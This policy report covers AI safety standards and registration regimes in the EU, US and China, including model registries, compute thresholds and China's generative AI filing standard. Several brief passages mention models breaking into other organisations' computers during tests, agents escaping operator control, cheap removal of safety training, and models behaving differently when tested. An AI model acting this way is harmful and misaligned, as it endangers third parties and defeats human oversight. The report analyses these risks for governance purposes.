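Guarding AI with conventional equipment is the easiest of these to justify, because the older standards still apply to the guard. It works only if a simple device can detect the danger. A switch can detect that a robot arm has moved too far, but no comparable switch exists for a chatbot giving bad medical advice.

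TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify extra properties and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. In 2023, SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a successor with requirements, numbered ISO/IEC TS 22440, and planned a joint group with the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508.

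Carmakers needed more detail than this, and they have three standards of their own:

- ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. Engineers grade each hazard from A to D according to how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still avoid the accident.
- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any fault. A camera may work exactly as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Engineers look for such situations and try to reduce the number that remain unknown.
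- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends both approaches to AI in vehicles. It covers training data, the design of the model and monitoring on the road, and asks developers for an argument that the AI is safe enough for its role.

Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, a manufacturer can accept a remaining risk if the medical benefit outweighs it. This makes sense for software that misses some tumours on scans but finds many that doctors overlook, though it would be a poor rule for a car's brakes. Each sector also has its own regulator, accident records and trained inspectors, so a general AI standard would have to fit into arrangements that already work reasonably well.

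Sector committees have the disadvantage of covering only their own products. A general-purpose model may be used in a car, a hospital and a bank, but none of the three sectors' committees is responsible for the model itself.

### How the EU moved machinery out of the AI Act

The EU faced this choice between general and sector rules in 2026. An AI system that halts a robot arm when a worker steps too close would have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in Section A products. For Section B products, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the sector's own law must supply the requirements.

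The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and serious incidents, and apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties also start for AI in Section A products. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to receive a presumption of conformity under machinery law. The delays in Europe's AI committee therefore still affect manufacturers.

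The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the change as excluding AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules. This need not reduce protection, because the legislators demanded a consistent level of it. But if the Commission is late with the new requirements, neither law will have specific high-risk rules for the robot arm's AI in the meantime.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component for all products. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a packing machine more efficient is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

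### One diagnostic device in three markets

Consider a program that marks possible tumours on CT scans of the lungs, which a company wants to sell in China, the EU and the United States. The main requirements and standards are as follows:

| Level | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | Chinese editions of ISO 13485 (quality management), ISO 14971 (risk) and IEC 62304 (software) | European editions of the same standards | ISO 13485, part of the FDA's quality rules since February 2026; ISO 14971 and IEC 62304, which the FDA recognises |
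| Sector | Registration with the medical products regulator, usually in the highest risk class; YY/T 1833 on AI medical devices; YY/T 1858 on testing lung-image software | Medical Device Regulation, with assessment by a notified body | FDA clearance; FDA guidance on AI software and planned updates |
| National or regional, across sectors | GB/T 45081, the voluntary Chinese edition of 42001 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2028; EN 18286 and the draft standards | The voluntary American edition of 42001; no general federal AI law |

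International standards save the company a good deal of work because it can build one quality system, one risk file and one software process, and use them in all three markets with local additions.

The duplication is clearest in quality management. ISO 13485 already requires procedures for controlling design changes, supervising suppliers, handling complaints and correcting problems. From August 2028, the AI Act will require procedures on many of the same subjects, and EN 18286 describes how to meet this requirement. The Act allows the company to combine the two in one system, but the company must still show that the system satisfies both sets of clauses.

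The Omnibus keeps medical devices in Section A but lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where a product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, which leaves companies a year to adjust. Companies that prepare earlier may build procedures they turn out not to need.

Suppose the program finds 92 of 100 tumours in a trial. ISO/IEC TS 4213 can help the company calculate and report that result, YY/T 1858 describes how to test this type of software, and ISO 14971 requires the company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. None of these standards sets a limit on how many tumours the program may miss. Regulators decide case by case whether 92 is enough, often by comparing the program with doctors or with an earlier device, so the same result could satisfy one regulator and not another.

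The standards leave the number open because a miss matters less if a radiologist also reads every scan. But because the number is open, a hospital cannot infer from a list of standards how often the program will fail on its own patients. It needs to see the trial data and know whether the people in the trial resembled its patients.

### Rivalry and cooperation in the international bodies

China wants a larger part in writing international standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) cites a State Administration for Market Regulation count of 29 general standards and 49 for particular sectors. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) reports that officials are also having 78 of China's national AI standards translated into 12 languages.

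The figure for international standards should be discounted somewhat because it includes standards still in development, including one on smart cities that had only been approved as a project. SESEC counted only six published SC 42 documents led by Chinese experts by the end of 2025. 付 also quotes a Chinese standards official, Fan Kefeng, who says EU bodies have adopted the China-led data quality standard ISO/IEC 5259-4 as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. They may use it as a reference, but by October 2026 the only AI standard that gave a presumption of conformity was EN 18286.

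Leading an international standard does not commit a country to following it. China leads ISO/IEC TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI, and Xinhua presents it as a basis for global consensus. Chinese experts have also discussed a national standard on the same subject, and some of the same people were drafting both documents. The Alibaba Cloud representative expected the national standard to borrow the international framework but change most of the technical content, because that content was unlikely to suit China directly.

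American concern is partly commercial. Wong (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argues that a country can strengthen its technological lead by setting standards rather than only following them. FDD's *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) links NIST's work on agents to the same concern and describes international technical bodies as forums that Chinese entities "often dominate". FDD is a national security research institute in Washington.

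China does not dominate SC 42, but its influence there has grown. ANSI runs the committee's secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, is due to chair it until the end of 2027. Chinese experts led one of its five main working groups in November 2024 and two by December 2025, including the group on data. Each country has one vote however many experts it sends, but the experts who draft the standards settle many details before a vote.

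The rivalry has not stopped routine standards work. JTC 1 held its November 2025 meeting in Chengdu, China (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025), and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists China, Russia and the United States among the voting members for the next meeting, in São Paulo. Companies have cooperated too. In 2024, GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* reported that Microsoft, Google and Meta were writing security standards for language models with Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu, through a Geneva-based group with links to the United Nations.

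Governments are meanwhile building separate forums. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes it as part of a strategy to set global AI rules with the support of developing countries, and places every founder in the Global South. But a comment by a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies points out that Serbia is also a founder. Another comment in the same collection warns against treating WAICO mainly as a rule-setting body, because its work also covers development and innovation.

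The United States and China still meet in the G20, whose innovation ministers, China's included, agreed a statement on 2 September that covers standards, according to Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The UN contributes mainly by bringing people together. ISO, IEC and ITU held an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul in December 2025, in response to a UN call for more cooperation. At a Shanghai forum in July 2026, where work began on global guidelines for AI in industrial robots, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill described governance and standards as interdependent. China Daily's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026) reports that he also wanted technical indicators to change as systems evolve. Updating indicators this way is sensible for AI, but committees that need dozens of countries to agree will struggle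 to do it.

### One global standard or several

One argument for a single global standard is that it would reduce costs. The lung-scan company would prefer one set of clauses, and small firms would benefit most because they have fewer people to read several sets. A single standard would also make better use of scarce expertise, since few people know how to test advanced AI and several committees now compete for their time. Some risks also cross borders. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk mitigation and safety standards need global cooperation because a system developed in one country can affect people in many others.

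There are also good arguments for national variation. Countries disagree about privacy, discrimination and political speech, and a standard they can all accept may avoid those subjects or treat them vaguely. Variation also limits the damage from mistakes. If every country had copied the old dresser standard, which tested dressers with empty drawers on a hard floor, no country would have had a better test to compare it with. When one committee tries a new method for testing agents, others can learn from it even if the method fails.

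Much of this conflict would disappear if countries shared measurement methods but set their own limits. Regulators in Beijing, Brussels and Washington could all count missed tumours the same way, on scans that represent their own patients, and still set different limits on the miss rate. The company would run one kind of test, and outsiders could see which regulator was stricter. SC 42 is well placed to write such methods, though so far its best-known documents are about management.

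Separate national limits work less well when harm spreads beyond the country that accepted the risk. If one government tolerates agents that sometimes escape their operator's control, computers in other countries are exposed too. A common minimum standard would therefore be more valuable here than in medicine, even if it took longer to negotiate. It would also be harder to write, because testers do not yet have a reliable way to measure how likely an agent is to escape.

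## Registration, notification and licensing of AI models

Before a regulator can apply any standard, national or global, it has to know which models exist and who controls them. Governments can require developers to publish information, notify an authority, register or obtain a licence. People often use these terms loosely, but the duties differ in what happens if the authority does nothing:

| Duty | What the developer must do | If the authority never responds |
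|---|---|---|
| Publication | Put information where anyone can read it | The release goes ahead, and outsiders can still use the information |
| Notification | Tell the authority about a model | The release goes ahead, and the public may never learn what the authority knows |
| Registration | Complete an entry in an official record before a set step, such as release | The release goes ahead once the entry is complete, but is illegal without one |
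| Licensing | Apply for approval and wait | The release cannot lawfully go ahead |

Regulators are often short of staff, which can create backlogs. A licensing backlog delays the release of safe and dangerous models alike, while a registration backlog allows both to be released.

Some rules fall between notification and licensing. Under US merger law, companies notify the government of a large merger, wait 30 days and may then complete it unless officials intervene. A register also works as a licence if an official must accept an entry before it counts, and China's filing procedure for generative AI services is closer to licensing than its name suggests.

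### What goes on the record

Suppose one company trains a language model, a second uses it to build a system that ranks job applicants, and a third offers it to the public as a chatbot. A government could register the model, the ranking system, the chatbot service or the company that developed the model. The EU has a database for systems and a notification duty for models, China's filing covers services, and a US bill of July 2026 would register developers.

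A register can list developers, services or models, and each choice leaves something out. With a list of developers, officials know whom to contact after an accident, but not which model was involved. A list of services misses models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) people download and run themselves. A list of models doesn't show whether anyone uses them to rank job applicants, for example.

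### The EU database of high-risk systems

Under Article 49 of the AI Act, the provider of a stand-alone high-risk system must register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. A public authority that uses such a system must also register its use, but a private employer need not. AI inside regulated products, such as the lung-scan program, is not listed in this database, and systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally instead. In practice, the first entries are due in December 2027, when the rules that define high-risk systems take effect.

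The provider's entry contains:

- The names and contact details of the provider and any representative in the EU.
- The system's trade name, and any other reference needed to identify and trace it.
- Its intended purpose, and the components and functions it supports.
- A short description of the data it uses and how it operates.
- Whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled, and in which member states.
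- Any certificate from a notified body, and the EU declaration of conformity.
- Instructions for use.

A public authority adds a link to the provider's entry, along with summaries of its own assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

Anyone can search most of the database. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the restricted section, which covers systems for policing, migration and border control and has fewer fields. This secrecy may stop suspects from learning how to avoid detection, but it also means the public will know least about the systems the state uses to coerce people.

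A database entry's main link to standards is the declaration of conformity, which names any harmonised standards the provider relied on. The entry has no field for test results or the underlying model. A job applicant could use the database to find out who made a ranking tool, but could not find its error rate there.

Some providers must register systems that are exempt from the high-risk requirements. Article 6(3) exempts a system that would otherwise count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. Software that sorts applications by job title might qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not.

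The Commission proposed ending registration for these self-exempted systems. According to the law firm Cooley, the European Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal and settled on a simplified entry. The final text removes two of the nine fields, the short summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of member states where it is available. The provider must still state which exemption it claims, keep its assessment on file and show it to the authorities on request.

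Keeping the entry matters more than losing the two fields, because without it outsiders would have no record of companies that exempted themselves. But deleting the reasons saves very little work, since the provider has to write them down anyway. The reasons were also the part most likely to help a journalist or a rival company spot a weak justification.

### Notifying the Commission of the largest models

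The EU's second duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes such risk when the computation used for training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point). The procedure in Article 52 works as follows:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so this can happen before the model is finished.
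2. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the computation.
3. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its status.
4. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model that no provider has reported to it, or one below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

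None of this requires the Commission's approval, so a provider may release the model without waiting for a reply. The status brings further duties, including evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft. The 2026 amendments did not change these duties.

A computing threshold is practical because developers can estimate how much computation a model will need before they train it. However, computation is only loosely related to danger, because better training methods let later models reach the same abilities with less of it.

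### American proposals for a registry

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to notify the US government when they trained models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A few months before Biden's order, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large models in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. They wanted developers to disclose information to the government so that officials would have a basis for later rules. The research organisation Convergence Analysis published a more detailed design in its 2024 report *AI Model Registries*, which Hadfield co-wrote with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng. Developers would report a model's architecture, size, training data and computation, and the registry might also collect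 the results of safety evaluations.

The Convergence design would enforce registration by prohibiting third parties from using unregistered models, with fines for developers as a fallback. Business customers would have their own reason to check a model's registration, so the government wouldn't have to find every offender. This would work less well for models that only their developers use, or for copies that people run at home.

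### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a registry of frontier developers, the first at the federal level according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The registration duty covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earned over $50 million in the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration. It must provide its names and addresses, its main owners and three points of contact. It must also pay a fee and renew the registration every year. The government would publish the list of registered developers without the contact details.

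Information about the models themselves would reach the government and the public through other duties in the bill:

- Publication: a developer reports on each new or substantially modified model before or at release, including the results of its risk assessments.
- Notification: a developer reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers also send confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
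- Evaluation: the very largest developers hire a private verification organisation, licensed by the government, to judge whether they control those risks adequately.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use, although developers would not need approval before release. A provisional suspension order would last 45 days, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless officials made a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

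By December Trahan had revised the bill and two rivals had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three proposals, none of which is law:

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on evaluation by independent organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on several of its subjects, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place.
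- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing bill. Independent organisations would examine a model, and the developer would need approval before releasing it.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

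FRONTIER combines notification with evaluation, and MONITOR requires licenses. SAFE AI is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether a company may release a model when the evaluators run out of time. If it may, the draft creates an evaluation duty with a veto. If it must wait for them to finish, a slow evaluator can block the release, just as a licensing office could by never replying.

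Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as formalising the Trump administration's current approach, which would make it a less abrupt change than it may seem. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

The SAFE AI draft has support from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, during which a developer could release several generations of models.

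### The argument for mandatory registration

The case for a compulsory register has four premises:

1. Authorities cannot oversee what they cannot see.
2. Lawmakers can define the thing to be registered.
3. Entries are comparable with one another.
4. Somebody uses them.

If all four hold, a register improves oversight. It is worth having if the improvement outweighs the expense and the risk of leaks.

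Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) supports the first premise. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, it and other groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". Officials may already learn a good deal from the safety reports companies publish and the tests they let the government run under voluntary agreements, but the groups argued that companies control how far voluntary transparency goes.

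That answer is strongest for models used only inside a company, which may be more capable than anything on sale. Such models can do harm before release, as in 2026, when several developers' models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. A register that starts at release would miss such models. The July FRONTIER bill avoids this by requiring companies to register a frontier model before developing it. The EU's duties are weaker here because the AI Act mainly covers models and systems that reach the European market. A high computing threshold leaves out most internal experiments, which companies may complain are too numerous to report.

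Open-weight copies are the main difficulty for the second premise. Once a developer publishes the weights, thousands of people can alter the model and share the results, often anonymously, and nobody could keep a registry of them up to date. Supporters can reply that a registry needs to include only the original model and the few substantially altered copies. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would cover the original model. The bill treats open-source release as a form of deployment and would bar developers from deploying a model unless they comply with a federal evaluation programme.

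Names and addresses are plausibly comparable, but risk assessments are much less so. Under the July FRONTIER bill, each verification organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods for the government to approve. The organisation then judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent organisations could reach different conclusions about the same model, and officials could not tell whether the difference came from the model or the method. Government rules on minimum assessment requirements would help, but someone would still have to develop the tests.

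Governments can easily create a register that nobody uses. The UK government made its register of public-sector algorithms compulsory for central departments in 2024. That November, The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had added a system since the change. Departments began to publish entries soon afterwards, which suggests that a duty to register works better when somebody outside government checks whether departments comply.

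The EU's AI Office is better placed to use the notifications it receives. It is solely responsible for many of the systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments let it demand access to these systems, inspect premises and fine companies that do not comply. After a serious incident, officials could use the list of notified models to identify other products that might have the same fault.

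Cost is a weak objection to requiring a short registry entry, but a stronger one to requiring a licence. A company that spends a billion dollars on AI can afford to report its owners and a telephone number. Testing every model before release costs far more, and the delay may cost more still. The objection is more reasonable for small firms, but the American thresholds exclude them. In the EU, a start-up with one high-risk system must register it, though the entry mostly repeats information from its technical documentation.

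Leaks are a more serious concern, because spies and criminals would want a file describing how a model could help someone build a weapon. The risk depends on what the authority collects. Theft of the FRONTIER list would do almost no harm, but the 2025 bill would let officials demand a model's code and weights. A sensible registry would store identifying details centrally and leave the weights with the developer for inspection on site.

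The argument justifies a short register of the largest developers and their models, including those used internally. It doesn't establish that registering a model makes it safer, because an accurate entry can describe a dangerous model. Supporters of licensing would have to add the premise that officials can tell safe models from unsafe ones before release, which is much stronger than any of the other four.

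### What a register needs from standards

Car registration works partly because every car has an identification number in a format set by an international standard, ISO 3779. AI models have no equivalent. A trade name is unreliable because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the name. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, identifies one set of weights exactly, but changing even one weight changes the hash. Rounding the weights to save memory therefore produces a new hash, although the model may behave almost as before. A standard could combine a hash with a version number and the identity of the parent model, and separately record the instructions, tools and filters that turn the model into a system.

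Computation needs an agreed measure because the thresholds depend on it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept two methods. One counts hardware:

computation = number of chips × running time × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved

Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed they would complete 2.6 × 10^25 operations. If the company assumes the chips achieved 40 per cent of that, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 and the company must notify the Commission. If it assumes 35 per cent, the total is 0.91 × 10^25 and the presumption of systemic risk does not apply.

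The other method uses the size of the model and of its training data:

computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. An outsider can more easily check how much computation was used in training if the company reports the number of each, but this method works only for common model designs.

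A standard also has to specify which computation counts. The AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The FRONTIER text counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) but does not mention synthetic data. It also includes integer operations, while the EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations. A developer that followed both laws could therefore report two different figures for the same model.

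Lawmakers have not agreed on when a modified model counts as a new one either. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the extra training used more than a third of the original training computation. The FRONTIER bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in deployment that makes a risk assessment necessary, such as releasing the weights. This definition is nearly circular, because a developer must know whether a change matters for risk before deciding whether to assess the risk. The bill leaves the criteria to a new official, who has 180 days to write them.

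Registries need common fields. Officials in Brussels and Washington could match their records if both used the same format for a model's identity, parent, computation, release status and responsible company. These fields raise few disputes over values, so an international committee could agree on them more easily than on how much risk is acceptable.

### A fine-tuned copy of an open model

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but below the US one.

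Now suppose a three-person firm downloads the model, trains it on another billion tokens of job applications and sells it as a tool for ranking candidates. The extra training takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or 0.006 per cent of the original. The rules would apply as follows:

- EU notification: none for the firm, because it stays far below the one-third test.
- EU database: the firm must register the tool as a high-risk system, but no field requires it to name Llama.
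- FRONTIER registry: no entry, because the original model is below 10^26 operations and the firm is too small.

This result is reasonable in Europe, where the record identifies the firm responsible for the new use. But if researchers later find a fault in Llama, the missing field would prevent officials from searching the database for every tool that inherited the fault. The American result is less clear for an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The firm's copy would count as a frontier model because the bill includes the original training run, but the firm might not be a "frontier developer" because it did only a tiny part of the training. Either way, the firm's size would keep it off the register.

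The definitions are less effective if the firm instead trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and posts the weights online. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported in 2023 that they had undone the safety training of Llama 2 chat models for less than $200 on a single chip. Such a change falls far below the threshold in the one-third test. The modified model also has no high-risk purpose, such as recruitment, so it need not appear in the EU database.

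A better definition would be based on what the modification did. It could require a new entry when somebody removes a model's safeguards or raises its score on a test of dangerous abilities by a set amount. That would need a standard test, and an anonymous modifier would probably ignore the duty. By then officials could do little, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. To prevent this, an authority has to act before the original release and have its evaluators test the model both with its safeguards removed and in the form the developer intends to publish.

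## How registration uses standards: China's filing of generative AI services

China's internet regulator, CAC, keeps a register of public generative AI services and uses a national standard as the entry test. A company that wants to launch a chatbot assesses it against the standard, and officials check the result before they issue a filing number. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the procedure.

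### Which services must file

Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, requires some providers to carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. It applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, as the law firm Han Kun explains in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023).

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies do not have to file internal assistants or models they use only for their own research, however capable those models are. China's register therefore does not include the internal models that the July FRONTIER bill in the United States was written to cover.

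Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi of the law firm Jincheng Tongda, in an August 2026 article on Sina, explain which procedure applies to a public service:

- Filing (*bei'an*) is for a company that offers its own model, or runs an open-source model that nobody has filed.
- Registration (*dengji*) is a lighter local procedure for an application that directly calls a model someone else has already filed.

A company that adds a filed model to its product may still have to register, though many assume their supplier's filing is enough. Zhu and Lü describe one that added a filed model through an API (a connection between programs) and launched without registering. Local officials disagreed with its reading of the rules and told it to correct the problem.

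A company that fine-tunes a model may have to file it rather than register. Writing prompts, connecting a document library or changing the output format normally doesn't change the model's status. Substantial retraining may create a new model that needs its own filing, but the public rules set no threshold. Zhu and Lü would consider whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed materially, who controls it and who is responsible for its output. These criteria are less predictable than the EU's one-third test, but they could cover a modification that uses little compute yet removes a model's safeguards.

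### From self-assessment to filing number

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the filing procedure:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the internet regulator and receives a filing form.
2. It assesses its own service and prepares the documents. These include a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
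3. It gives the provincial office these documents and test accounts for the service.
4. Provincial officials review the documents and run their own safety tests. If the service fails, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
5. CAC reviews the documents and the technology a second time. If the service fails here, the company has to start a new filing.
6. If the service passes, CAC issues a number and adds the service to a public list.

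The company must supply two test accounts, one with its extra content filters on and one with them off. This lets officials see how much the service's good behaviour depends on the filters, which matters because users often find ways around them.

Local registration does not require a safety assessment report. The company says who runs the application and which filed model it calls, and the local office issues a launch number. Once a product is live, its operator must display the model's name and its filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

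### The older algorithm registry

Companies often confuse model filing with algorithm filing, which began in 2022. According to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), the 2022 rules cover algorithms that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter searches or make dispatch decisions. Rules from January 2023 extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", which includes generated voices and images, and to the companies that supply the technology.

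The older procedure requires less of the applicant. According to the Guangzhou guide, a provider has ten working days after starting the service to enter its details, a self-assessment and a public explanation of the algorithm in an online system. A company can file a recommendation algorithm after launch, but it has to put a chatbot through technical tests first. A chatbot may need both filings, and the two registers use separate numbers.

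### From TC260-003 to GB/T 45654-2025

The Interim Measures require a safety assessment but don't specify what it should contain. The cybersecurity committee, TC260, specified this in February 2024 in technical document TC260-003. According to the translation published as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), companies that file should carry out the assessment using the methods in the document's ninth chapter, either themselves or through a hired assessor, and submit the report. Each provision gets a result of "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable".

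A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, then took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with the national cybersecurity emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), CSET's full English text, describes the standard as supporting filing, registration, testing and evaluation.

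The document combines several kinds of standard. Parts of it resemble a management-system standard: companies must train the people who label data, obtain consent for personal information and keep backups. Other parts fix test methods and pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
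| Filtered training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
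| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The company writes the questions. Its main bank must contain at least 2,000, and each of the two refusal banks must contain at least 500. The company must update all three banks every month, and its list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords every week.

The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, on questions chosen because they are risky. A pass therefore does not mean that one in ten ordinary answers is unacceptable.

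The limit on refusals prevents developers from passing with a model that declines anything sensitive. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so developers have to train the model to discuss these topics in a way that officials accept.

### What the 31 risks cover

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 risks, which the standard sorts into five groups:

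- Eight concern "socialist core values". They include subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation, privacy and personal information.
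- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information and automatic control.

Only a few of the 31 risks are plainly political, and most governments restrict some of the rest. Still, the political group gets the most attention. The main question bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the others. The keyword list needs at least 200 entries for each risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second, with no minimum for privacy or health. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) judged that the draft standard focused mainly on "content the Communist Party finds objectionable", which included pornography and defamation as well as criticism of the party. Much the same judgement applies to the final list.

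The single pass mark makes the imbalance worse. Suppose a company writes the minimum of 20 questions about endangering someone's health in a bank of 2,000. An assessor who draws 1,000 at random will get about ten of them. The model could fail all ten, lose only one percentage point and still pass.

None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability as frontier developers use the term. An answer that explained how to make a poison would probably count under health or terrorism, but the assessor checks only the model's written answers to set questions. No test measures whether the model gives a novice real help with a weapon, uses tools to carry out a cyberattack, or behaves differently when it detects a test.

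The 2024 document did tell providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of generative AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard leaves the passage out. TC260 may have thought its risk frameworks were a better place for it. An applicant can now meet every requirement in the standard without considering these risks.

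### How a recommended standard becomes compulsory

GB/T 45654 is only a recommended standard, and several of its pass marks, including those for refusals, are in an appendix marked "for reference", so in theory a company could ignore them.

In practice a company needs a filing number, and the officials who issue it need some basis for judging the application. Guangzhou's guide doesn't name the standard, but it calls for the same materials, such as blocked keywords, test questions and labelling rules. A company with its own method would have to persuade two levels of government that the method was as good, and it could not launch while they decided, so most will find it easier to follow the standard.

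The requirements that an official can check with a test account are likely to constrain developers most. Others, such as consent from everyone whose personal information is in the training data, have to be checked against company records. CSET doubts that the more stringent measures are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### The mandatory labelling standard

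GB 45438-2025, the standard on labels for AI-generated content, is mandatory in its own right. Government measures require the labels, and the standard sets their format. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content* notes, for example, that a visible label can be the word "AI" inserted in the text. Online content also needs hidden metadata that lets officials trace its origin.

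Officials can enforce this standard without a register, because they can see when a video on any platform lacks the label and act at once. In April 2026 they punished three platforms for labelling failures, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The penalties included warnings and orders to correct the problem. Officials also penalised individual staff.

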